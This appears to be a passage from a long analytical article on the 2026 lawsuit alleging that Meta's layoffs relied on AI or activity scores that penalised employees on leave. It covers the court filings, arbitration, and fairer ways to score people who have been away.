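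Since October 2025, California employment regulations have also forbidden employers to use automated-decision systems that discriminate on the basis of traits such as disability or sex, including through disparate impact, as Carlton Fields notes. The definition of such systems covers a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one. If Meta's managers consulted a computed ranking, making the final choice themselves would not exempt it from the rules.

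Two further provisions could matter for a layoff. Evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a claim or a defence. Employers must also keep automated-decision data for four years, so any covered scores from May 2026 should exist until 2030. Meta's best argument would be that no such system played a part in the layoffs. If that failed, it could still argue that a criterion was job-related and necessary.

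New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known law on AI in employment, does not cover layoffs. It requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated tool for an "employment decision", which section 20-870 of the city's Administrative Code defines as screening candidates for employment or employees for promotion. A company that used the same score for promotions would need an audit, but that audit would not cover leave or disability.

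### Would the claims hold for a spreadsheet?

Nearly all of them would. Suppose a manager typed each person's output into a spreadsheet, added it up without adjusting for leave, and dismissed the people with the lowest totals.

| Claim | Must the employee prove intent? | Must she compare groups? | Does it depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMLA interference | No | No | No |
| ADA, denial of an accommodation | No | No | No |
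| ADA, criteria that screen people out | No | Not always | No |
| Pregnancy Discrimination Act, intentional | Yes | No, though it can help | No |
| Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, penalty for an accommodation | She must link the penalty to the accommodation | No | No |
| Title VII disparate impact | No | Yes | No |
| California's automated-decision rules, disparate impact | No | Usually | No, but they require a computational process |

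Of the rules in the table, only California's depend on the technology used, and they can apply even when no AI is involved. They exclude ordinary spreadsheet software as long as it does not make an employment decision. A spreadsheet that only stores ratings would fall outside them, but one with a formula that ranks people and marks the bottom tenth for dismissal might be covered. The state's general ban on discrimination would apply in either case.

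## The evidence put before the court

Judge Orrick refused the emergency order four days after the plaintiffs sued, before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. He had to rely largely on declarations, which are sworn written statements, and Sellers reports that the two sides' declarations conflicted sharply.

### Two accounts of how Meta chose

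The complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), alleges that the layoff list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Meta responds mainly through Linh Doan, the human resources director, who made one declaration opposing the emergency order and a more detailed one on 23 July. CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* describes the second.

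| | What the plaintiffs allege | What Doan swears |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | AI systems scored and ranked people for the list | Business leaders chose, and AI neither selected anyone nor helped |
| On what basis | Performance ratings, activity data, AI-token usage and AI-adoption scores | Job level, past performance, latest rating, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and reporting structure |
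| Keystrokes | Meta drew a productivity score from activity data | Neither HR nor business leaders could access the data from the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) |
| Leave | Meta kept its systems running while people were away, so their scores fell | Leaders applied the same criteria to everyone and could not see who had taken leave |

Doan says the criteria were fixed before leaders selected anyone, each had a business rationale, and leaders could not depart from them. Each leader applied one or more of them to a "decisional unit", which seems to mean the group of employees that leader had to cut from. Reporting structure, which Meta calls "spans and layers", covers how many people report to a manager and how many levels separate an employee from Mark Zuckerberg.

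This account is specific enough for records to confirm or contradict it. If leaders wrote criteria for each unit before choosing names, dated documents should exist, and an outsider applying those criteria should arrive at roughly the same list. The account's weakness is that leaders could use "one or more" of eight criteria, and a leader who knows a unit well can guess whom a given criterion will remove. An arbitrator would therefore want to know who picked the criteria for each unit and what information they had at the time.

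Doan's evidence weakens the keystroke theory most. She says Meta launched MCI on 22 April, when the selection process was "already well underway" and leaders had confirmed some of their decisions. MCI recordings could not have affected those decisions, but they could have affected any made in the four weeks before the notices went out.

Business Standard's report that tracking started earlier inside Meta's AI unit and the data exposure revealed in June do not fit easily with her account. But neither shows that anyone planning the layoffs looked at the recordings, and the exposure may have begun after the notices went out. A log of who opened the files before 20 May would be much better evidence than either.

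The two accounts of who drew up the list may be closer than they look. Doan refers to "business leaders", not to each employee's own manager, and says they had no access to information about leave. A direct manager would normally know that someone on the team was at home with a new baby, so the people choosing probably didn't work closely with the employees they chose among, which is part of what the plaintiffs object to. They would have had to rely on records, most obviously performance ratings.

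### Whether "made by people" answers the claim

Meta's standard reply to the suit is that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Even if true, that might not answer the claims about leave. This is an inference from the criteria Doan lists, and no judge or arbitrator is known to have ruled on it.

Doan's declaration could be accurate in every detail about how a leader chose whom to cut, and an engineer could still have lost her job because she took leave. For example, a leader who has to cut one of two engineers at the same level might keep the one with the better rating, with no activity data or AI tools and without knowing whether either had been away. The other engineer's rating might be lower only because her manager marked her down for spending four months of 2025 on leave.

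Her evidence about equal treatment is a good answer to the charge that leaders set out to remove people who had taken leave. It helps Meta less with other claims, because a leader who can't see that someone was away can't allow for it, and if a rating already reflects the absence, applying it "uniformly" passes the penalty on. Xin Liu's case against Amway survived for a similar reason.

This argument only works if absence lowered ratings at Meta, and there is little public evidence that it did. That evidence is mostly the plaintiffs' own accounts, such as that of the engineer who says his manager lowered his rating for "broken time". If Meta told managers to rate people only on the months they had worked, and managers did so, then past ratings were a fair criterion and Doan's account almost fully answers the argument. It is not publicly known whether Meta gave that instruction.

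Leave could also have lowered ratings by reducing employees' AI use. CXM points out that Doan's declaration does not address whether AI use counted towards the ratings leaders relied on.

Meta has elsewhere denied basing layoff decisions or performance reviews on AI usage, according to Wiessner in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. That seems to conflict with eWeek's report that Meta made AI adoption a formal part of reviews. Both could be right, depending on when the change took effect and whether Meta's denial covers only token counts.

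Doan's statement that AI did not "calculate performance scores" leaves open whether AI usage influenced the ratings. A manager could look at a dashboard of AI usage and be influenced by it when entering a rating, without using AI to produce that rating.

### The order of 17 July

To get a temporary restraining order, the plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to win, that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favoured them and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts in the Ninth Circuit will sometimes accept "serious questions going to the merits" instead of a likely win, but only if plaintiffs show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favour and meet the other two parts of the test.

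Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised serious questions but were not likely to win. He also found that the balance of hardships did not tip in their favour, Manatt reports, so they could not meet the lower standard either.

On the merits, the plaintiffs couldn't show how Meta had used AI because, as Orrick put it, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports that the judge believed he had to accept Meta's denials because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut them.

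The order does not establish that Meta's account is true. According to Black, Orrick wrote that discovery in the arbitrations "will be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants". Doan describes choices that many other people made, and nobody has yet cross-examined her about how she knows what they did. An arbitrator might reasonably want to hear from the leaders who made them.

The order also falls short of what the plaintiffs' lawyers suggested in their news release, which said it confirmed "that the core of this case is moving forward". The core of the case was always going to arbitration, whatever Orrick decided, and "serious questions" means only that the claims deserve a proper hearing.

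However, he said he could reconsider if they produced evidence of "whether and how AI was used in an improper manner". The lawyers publicly asked current and former Meta employees who knew how the company had chosen whom to lay off to contact them. This was sensible because one colleague who had seen a ranking could have changed the case. The request also shows how little evidence they had from inside the selection process when they sued.

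### Harms that money can repair

The plaintiffs cited the loss of health cover, leave, shares and visas, and argued that nobody could reverse the layoffs once Meta had completed them. Orrick thought that damages, back pay or similar remedies in arbitration could make up for all of these harms except the loss of a visa. Sellers notes that Orrick cited earlier rulings involving Hawaiian Airlines and the University of Arizona. According to MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026), Orrick wrote that he was not "downplaying the serious consequences of being laid off from employment", but did not find irreparable harm.

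Wiessner reports that Erin Connell, representing Meta, had argued at a hearing the day before that the workers were losing only the employer's subsidy for their insurance, not the coverage itself.

Connell's point is fair for anyone who can afford to pay the full premium and claim it back later, but less convincing for someone who can't, because an award a year later doesn't replace missed treatment. Barbara Cowan's point that a parent gets no second chance to bond with a new baby is weaker than it first sounds, because a laid-off parent can still be at home with the baby. The parent loses pay and the right to return to the job, but an arbitrator can put a value on the lost pay and order reinstatement.

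### The four visa holders

Orrick had signalled at the hearing that he would look more closely at the four plaintiffs on work visas, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*. They appear in the case as Does 4, 9, 15 and 26. Sellers reports that they could not work during the 60-day grace period after their jobs ended. An arbitrator can award back pay but cannot restore lost immigration status.

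"Loss of immigration is different," Orrick wrote. He thought it "likely" amounted to irreparable harm but wanted more information before making a finding, so he ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had chosen the four.

Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* calls this "partial relief", which overstates it. The order let Meta proceed with all 26 dismissals, and the deadline for the explanation fell a day after the first separations were due. For anyone who left on 22 July, a full 60 days would have ended on 20 September.

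Doan's second declaration gave the explanation, which remains the most detailed public account of how Meta says it chose particular people.

| Plaintiff | Leave or accommodation | Meta's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doe 4, scientist | On parental leave when the notice came | Job level, then lower performance than the colleagues Meta kept |
| Doe 26, scientist | Back from parental leave for less than two weeks | Job level, then past performance |
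| Doe 9, designer | Had an approved accommodation | Lacked specialised experience that the business had come to need |
| Doe 15, engineer | Had a health condition and requested leave | A rating of "Met Most Expectations", which Meta treats as below expectations |

Meta's answer is strongest on Doe 15. The company says he received his rating before his health condition arose and before he requested leave. If those dates are right, the leave can't have lowered the rating.

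Doe 4's year-end rating for 2025 was "Consistently Met Expectations", which Meta describes as "the lowest rating that does not fall below expectations". His leave could have affected that rating if he was away for part of 2025, but not if it began in 2026.

The same question applies to Doe 26. If she received her notice on 20 May with everyone else, she had returned from leave no earlier than 6 May. A single unbroken leave would therefore have started in 2025 only if it lasted more than about 18 weeks. A shorter leave could not have affected her 2025 rating, although an earlier absence or a difficult pregnancy might have.

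Meta also says that it kept 13 people in Doe 4's cohort who were on leave or had recently taken it. This is evidence that leave did not automatically lead to a layoff, but calculating a layoff rate for leave-takers also requires the number Meta cut from the same cohort. If Doe 4 was the only one, the rate was 1 in 14, or 7%, below the company-wide figure of about 10%. If Meta cut five others, it was 6 in 19, or 32%.

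For Doe 26, Meta instead describes the employees it cut. It says it cut nearly 40% of her team, and that nobody else it cut from her cohort had any history of leave. A cut that large gave her a substantial chance of losing her job whether or not she had taken leave. But Meta doesn't say how many people with a history of leave it kept. If Doe 26 was the only person in the cohort who had taken leave, there is no other leave-taker whose outcome can be compared with hers.

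Doe 9 is the only one of the four whose ratings apparently played no part in the decision. Meta says the accommodation was irrelevant to it. An arbitrator could check whether leaders had listed the missing experience as a criterion before they looked at names, and whether the designers they kept had that experience.

Orrick singled out these four because of their visas, so the other 22 could have stronger or weaker cases. Meta is not known to have given a public explanation for each of them. There is also no public report of whether the four found new sponsors in time.

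### The August filings and hearing

The plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction was their second chance. Meta filed its opposition on 10 August, arguing that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). Meta was presumably worried that anyone with a similar arbitration agreement could ask a court to halt a layoff. It also argued that the plaintiffs could get everything they were asking the court for through the individual arbitrations they had already filed.

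That second argument works well for back pay and reinstatement, which arbitrators can order at the end of a case, but less well for the audit. Each arbitrator decides one worker's claim and might see no need to examine how Meta chose among thousands of others. The worker would have to persuade the arbitrator that company-wide records matter to that claim, and Meta could object that the request is too broad.

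The timing also made the injunction harder to win. Many of the separations were due on 22 July, so by the hearing on 24 August an injunction would have had to reinstate people who had already lost their jobs. Judges are usually more reluctant to order reinstatement than to keep things as they are.

At the hearing, Miller reports, Orrick said the current record did not persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. He thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where they could also ask for the independent audit. He had not found success likely in July either, so his remarks suggest that five more weeks had not produced the evidence he had asked for. In the meantime, Doan's second declaration had added to Meta's account by giving reasons for four of the selections.

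These were remarks at a hearing, not a ruling. By early December 2026, there was no public report of a written decision on the injunction, an appeal or any result from the arbitrations. Orrick may well have ruled without attracting news coverage, since a decision in line with his remarks would have been expected. Either side could appeal a decision on the injunction, but it would mainly concern temporary relief and would not decide whether Meta had penalised staff for taking leave.

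### What arbitration will keep private

Someone may finally examine Meta's records in the arbitrations, but the hearings are confidential, so the public will probably learn very little about what the records contain. Christine Webber, a lawyer at Cohen Milstein who represents workers but is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even an employee who proves that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

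With separate hearings, the 26 Meta plaintiffs may each have to prove the same thing. If one arbitrator orders Meta to produce its selection records, and they show that ratings fell during leave, the next arbitrator need not order the same records or reach the same conclusion from them. The plaintiffs' lawyers would know what to ask for in later cases if they represent all 26 and the confidentiality terms allow them to use what they have learned. The thousands of laid-off employees who did not sue would not have this advantage.

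Some information may still become public, because California law requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about the employment cases they handle, including the employer's name, which side won and the size of any award (Code of Civil Procedure, section 1281.96). If either side asks a court to confirm or overturn an award, parts of the decision may also enter the public record. If Meta settles, the public may learn only that a case ended. Even when a worker loses, the published result would not show whether Meta never scored people on activity or the worker couldn't prove that it had.

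*Mobley v. Workday* shows how differently a case can go without an arbitration agreement. Job applicants accuse Workday, which makes hiring software for employers, of unlawfully filtering people out by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. It has no arbitration agreements with the people who apply to its customers, so the case has gone ahead in open court as a nationwide collective action, a single lawsuit that applicants aged 40 and over with similar claims can join. Evidence about how the software works can help all of them, and anyone can read the judge's rulings.

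The Workday plaintiffs also have an easier starting point because they are challenging a product that Workday sells to employers, while the Meta plaintiffs must first show that an automated score played any part in the layoffs. But the Workday case, which is in open court, began in 2023 and was still pending in July 2026. Companies say that arbitration is faster and cheaper, and a Meta employee may get a decision sooner than the Workday applicants do, though that decision might never become public.

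## Fairer ways to score someone who has been away

An employer that ranks people on activity data has to decide how to treat days spent on leave. A raw total put Carla below Erik, although she produced 100 units a day and he produced 80. The table shows how five alternatives would score them under the same invented formula, with 20 points for activity and 80 for the manager's assessment. The last two drop the activity points and rescale the assessment to 100.

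| Method | Carla | Erik | Carla, if the method goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | 72.8 | 76.0 | |
| Output divided by days worked | 82.0 | 76.0 | 79.1, if she was slow after returning |
| Last 20 working days only | 82.0 | 76.0 | 72.0, if she had just returned |
| Last score before leave | 82.0 | 76.0 | 74.0, if she was new to the job then |
| No activity data | 77.5 | 75.0 | 71.3, if her manager took off 5 points for the leave |
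| A reviewer judges the work | 77.5 | 75.0 | 71.3, if her raw total swayed the reviewer by 5 points |

### Dividing output by days worked

Dividing Carla's 7,000 units by 70 days instead of 130 requires only the dates of her leave and counts everything she produced. It is also close to the EEOC's advice on disability leave.

It works badly for someone with only a few days on record. Suppose Carla's and Erik's output varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 40 units, and that one day's output tells us nothing about the next. The standard deviation of Carla's average depends on how many days she worked:

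70 days: 40 / √70 ≈ 4.8 units

5 days: 40 / √5 ≈ 17.9 units

The chance that luck would put her average below Erik's is about 14% with five days of records and almost zero with 70. Luck could equally raise her average, so short records produce too many very high and very low scores. But a layoff list includes only the low ones, so a company could adjust scores correctly on average and still lay off too many people who had been away. It would do better to set a minimum number of days before looking at any scores, and to use other evidence for anyone below it.

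Dividing by days worked also treats the first weeks back as ordinary weeks. If Carla works at half speed for 20 days, her average falls to 86 and her overall score to 79.1. At the software company GitLab, the *Leave of Absence Toolkit for Team Members and Managers* tells returning staff to agree on a ramp-up timeline with their manager, because "ramping up gradually is normal and expected". An employer could leave the agreed ramp-up weeks out of the score too. Carla would then have 5,000 units over 50 days, or 100 a day. The employer should fix the length of the ramp-up in advance, or a manager could extend it for favourites.

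### Choosing which days to compare

Scoring everyone on the last 20 working days can penalise someone who has just returned from leave. If Carla has come back at half speed, she has 1,000 units to Dan's 2,000 and gets only 10 of the 20 activity points. It is better to choose dates when she was at work and score her colleagues on the same dates.

Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal preferred this method in *Eversheds Legal Services Ltd v. De Belin* (2011). The law firm Eversheds had to cut one of two lawyers in a property team. One criterion was "lock up", the time between doing a piece of work and receiving the client's payment. Ms Reinholz was on maternity leave on the measurement date and had no client files, so the firm gave her the maximum of 2 points. Mr De Belin got 0.5 for his actual figure. She finished with 27.5 points to his 27, and he lost his job.

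The male lawyer had pointed out that his colleague would also have scored 0.5 if Eversheds had measured her just before her maternity leave, which would have brought her total down to 26. The tribunal ruled that Eversheds had discriminated against him because of his sex. It accepted that an employer may sometimes have to favour someone on maternity leave, but only as far as is reasonably necessary to remove the disadvantage. It thought the best solution was to measure both lawyers on her last day at work, since there was "no magic in the date".

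The ruling does not bind US courts, but its reasoning applies to any ranking. Giving Carla the maximum for activity would do no harm, because she would have earned it anyway. If Erik had been on leave, the same policy would have raised his activity score from 16 points to 20 at a colleague's expense. Another option discussed in the case was to use the other candidates' average. For Carla that would be 11,700 units, or 18 points, which is less than she earned.

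Using the same dates also corrects for busy periods. If the team launched a product while Carla was away, dividing by days worked would compare her ordinary weeks with her colleagues' busiest ones. In a large team, though, people take leave at different times and may have few working days in common. The company could then compare each person's output with the team average on the days that person worked.

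The weeks just before a leave can be unrepresentative too. In the Employment Tribunal case *Ms R Smith Ms E Beaver v Yours Clothing Ltd*, Ms Beaver said the company gave her little work in the last months of her pregnancy, then scored her on the 12 months before her maternity leave. She argued that the scoring period should have started much earlier.

There is no fixed minimum amount of work an employer needs to see before assessing someone. The European Court of Justice found that a French employer discriminated against Mme Thibault by denying her an annual assessment because she had been at work for less than six months, partly owing to maternity leave. She had worked 152 days that year. Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal, discussing her case, thought a request based on a single week's work would have been different.

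### Carrying an old rating forward

One clear advantage of reusing the last score from before the leave is that the leave cannot have lowered it. Meta makes this argument about Doe 15. If Carla worked throughout the previous review period as she does now, she gets 82.

But suppose she was new to the job then, produced 85 units a day and got 57 points from her manager. Her old score is 17 + 57 = 74, so she would lose her job to Erik because of how she worked many months ago. An old score can also be too high for someone whose work has since got worse.

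The earlier score may also reflect a leave. If Carla had been away for 60 days in the previous period too, and the company had counted those days as zeros, carrying the score forward would give her 72.8 again. In anonymous posts quoted by Fortune (2025), people described something similar at Meta. They claimed that employees with excellent records had lost their jobs after parental or medical leave when the company cut staff it described as low performers in February 2025. One person wrote that they had exceeded expectations for years, had a baby in 2024 and were then laid off. These claims are unverified, but they show why a company should check what an old rating covered before reusing it.

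### When the software misses the work

Hana, another invented employee, is blind and works with a screen reader and voice commands. She gets as much done as Dan, but the monitoring software misses part of her work and records only 70 units a day. She took no leave, so dividing her total of 9,100 units by her 130 days still gives 70. She gets 14 of the 20 activity points both before and after the adjustment.

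The company could multiply her count by 100/70. But it would have to compare the log with her finished work to find that number, after which it would no longer need the log.

The EEOC says that an employee who has to use a different method because of a disability "must be evaluated accordingly". Its example is Rhoda, a deaf trainer who speaks through a sign language interpreter. Her supervisor usually rates trainers on how they use their voices, but he can rate Rhoda on her body language, facial expressions and choice of words instead. Hana likewise needs a different measure of her work.

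### Leaving activity data out

Without activity data, Carla and Dan both score 77.5 and Erik scores 75. Hana would also score 77.5 if her manager rated her as highly as Dan. The company would probably lose little by dropping keystrokes and token counts, since they are poor measures of the quality of an engineer's work. It would lose more by dropping a measure like lock up, which at least relates to something the business needs.

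Official British guidance shows that an employer can choose people for layoff without monitoring them. Acas, a public body that advises on workplace disputes, includes a sample scoring scheme in *Step 5* that gives up to 15 points for performance, 15 for skills, 5 for disciplinary record and 5 for attendance. Acas says the attendance score must exclude absences related to disability, pregnancy or maternity.

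Even this scheme could penalise Carla. It gives 9 points for meeting all of a role's objectives and 6 for meeting some. If her manager set objectives for 130 days and never reduced them, she could drop from 9 to 6 with no software involved. Dropping activity data also gives more weight to the manager's opinion, and managers can mark people down for being away.

### Reviewers who have seen a score

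A reviewer who reads Carla's code and design documents can assess her work without counting her days. To keep the comparison fair, the reviewer should look at the same number of randomly chosen pieces from each person. Asking for everyone's three best pieces would favour Dan, who had 130 days to produce them. The reviewer should also write down their reasons. *Redundancy*, a note by the British law firm Irwin Mitchell, warns that a manager's personal opinion is unlikely to be enough without supporting evidence.

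The main danger is that the reviewer has already seen the low score. In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues tested how far an earlier number sways a rating, using an online experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK. Participants read the same short description of a subordinate who had met most of her goals, got on well with colleagues and showed moderate creativity. Some were told they had given her 51 out of 100 the year before, and others 91. They had to consider whether this year's rating should be higher or lower, then choose a number.

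| | Average rating after seeing 51 | Average rating after seeing 91 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 |
| Asked for two reasons the old rating might be wrong | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 |

Asking for reasons nearly halved the gap, but mostly by lowering the ratings given by people who had seen the high number. Those who had seen 51, whose situation resembles Carla's, raised their ratings by only about 2 points. The scenario was fictional and very simple, and Nagtegaal and colleagues say the effect could be smaller in real life. Last year's rating is also evidence about an employee, so giving it some weight was reasonable, but a raw total that is low because of leave deserves much less.

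People can be swayed by a computer's recommendation too. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to pick three of five job candidates for interview, giving them four minutes per set. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. The experiment was about race and hiring, so it does not show how managers would treat a colleague back from leave.

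Evidence also suggests that managers resist low scores. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers could use or ignore an algorithm's rating of a hypothetical employee. About 60% used a high rating, but only about 42% used a low one. Their reluctance was linked to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee. A manager who works with Carla might therefore protect her from a bad score. Senior leaders choosing among people they hardly know, as seems to have happened at Meta, would have less reason to protect her.

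In the same experiment, 63% of managers used the low rating when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback. They felt they understood the algorithm better. This is good only if the score is right. A manager who understands the formula but doesn't know it counted leave as zeros may trust Carla's low score more.

Hiding the activity score may not be enough. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in a study summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, examined a financial firm where a software fault in 2016 stopped managers from seeing employees' self-ratings. Managers relied less on the self-ratings but seemed to use the previous year's ratings instead. It would be safer for a reviewer to record a first judgement before seeing any current or past score.

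Reviewers also need a real chance to change the result. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, describes human oversight as weak evidence of fairness unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system. But it doesn't assume that overruling a system improves decisions, and cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made exceptions more often made worse hires on average.

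### Checks before the list is final

Holland & Hart advise employers to test their method before finalising a layoff. The order of the checks matters because a company that adjusts scores after seeing the names can choose whom to help.

1. Mark leave periods. Before calculating any scores, HR fixes the criteria and marks each person's leave, reduced hours and agreed ramp-up. Employees should check their own entries, because records can be wrong. BDBF (2025), a British employment law firm, gives the example of pregnancy-related sickness that nobody recorded as such. People still on leave need the same chance, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Managing redundancy for pregnant employees or those on maternity leave* (2023) tells employers to consult them too.
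2. Keep the reasons for absence from reviewers. HR gives them adjusted scores for everyone, without showing whose scores changed.
3. Rerun the list. HR does the same rescoring and comparison of layoff rates that an auditor would, but before anyone loses a job.
4. Examine the people who move. If the company has to cut one of the three, Carla comes off the list and Erik goes on it. He deserves an equally careful look, since his count might be low because he spent weeks training new colleagues. The reviewer should not know which of them moved in which direction.
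5. Record what each score contributed. Carla's entry would show 62 points from her manager and 20 for activity, up from 10.8 before the adjustment. It should include the evidence for each score and the reason for any override. Acas asks for written evidence on every criterion, and BDBF says employees should learn their score and be able to challenge it.

These checks would still miss Hana. She has no leave to exclude, so her score stays the same when HR reruns the list. Before any scoring, the people who handle accommodations need to tell HR which employees a measure doesn't suit.

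### The cost and privacy risk of using leave records

The checks need not take long. In the invented company of 1,000, rescoring took eight people off the list and put eight others on it. If a reviewer spent three hours on each of the 16, the work would take 48 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 employees this way would take 3,000 hours.

The privacy risk is harder to contain. A file of leave dates can reveal a pregnancy or a serious illness even if it gives no reasons, because colleagues can often guess what a 12-week absence was for. Federal rules require employers to keep the medical information in leave and accommodation requests confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files. The data exposure at Meta in June shows that internal access controls can fail.

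HR usually holds the leave dates already, so most of the added risk comes from copying them into a new system. A small team can adjust the scores using only the dates, not diagnoses, and log who opens the file. After the layoffs, keeping the file in restricted storage is safer than deleting it. Deletion would prevent later leaks, but it would also destroy the evidence that the company had corrected the scores, and California's four-year retention rule might forbid it. A company that cannot make these adjustments securely would probably do better to exclude activity data from its layoff decisions, although it would still need to check whether past ratings had penalised leave.
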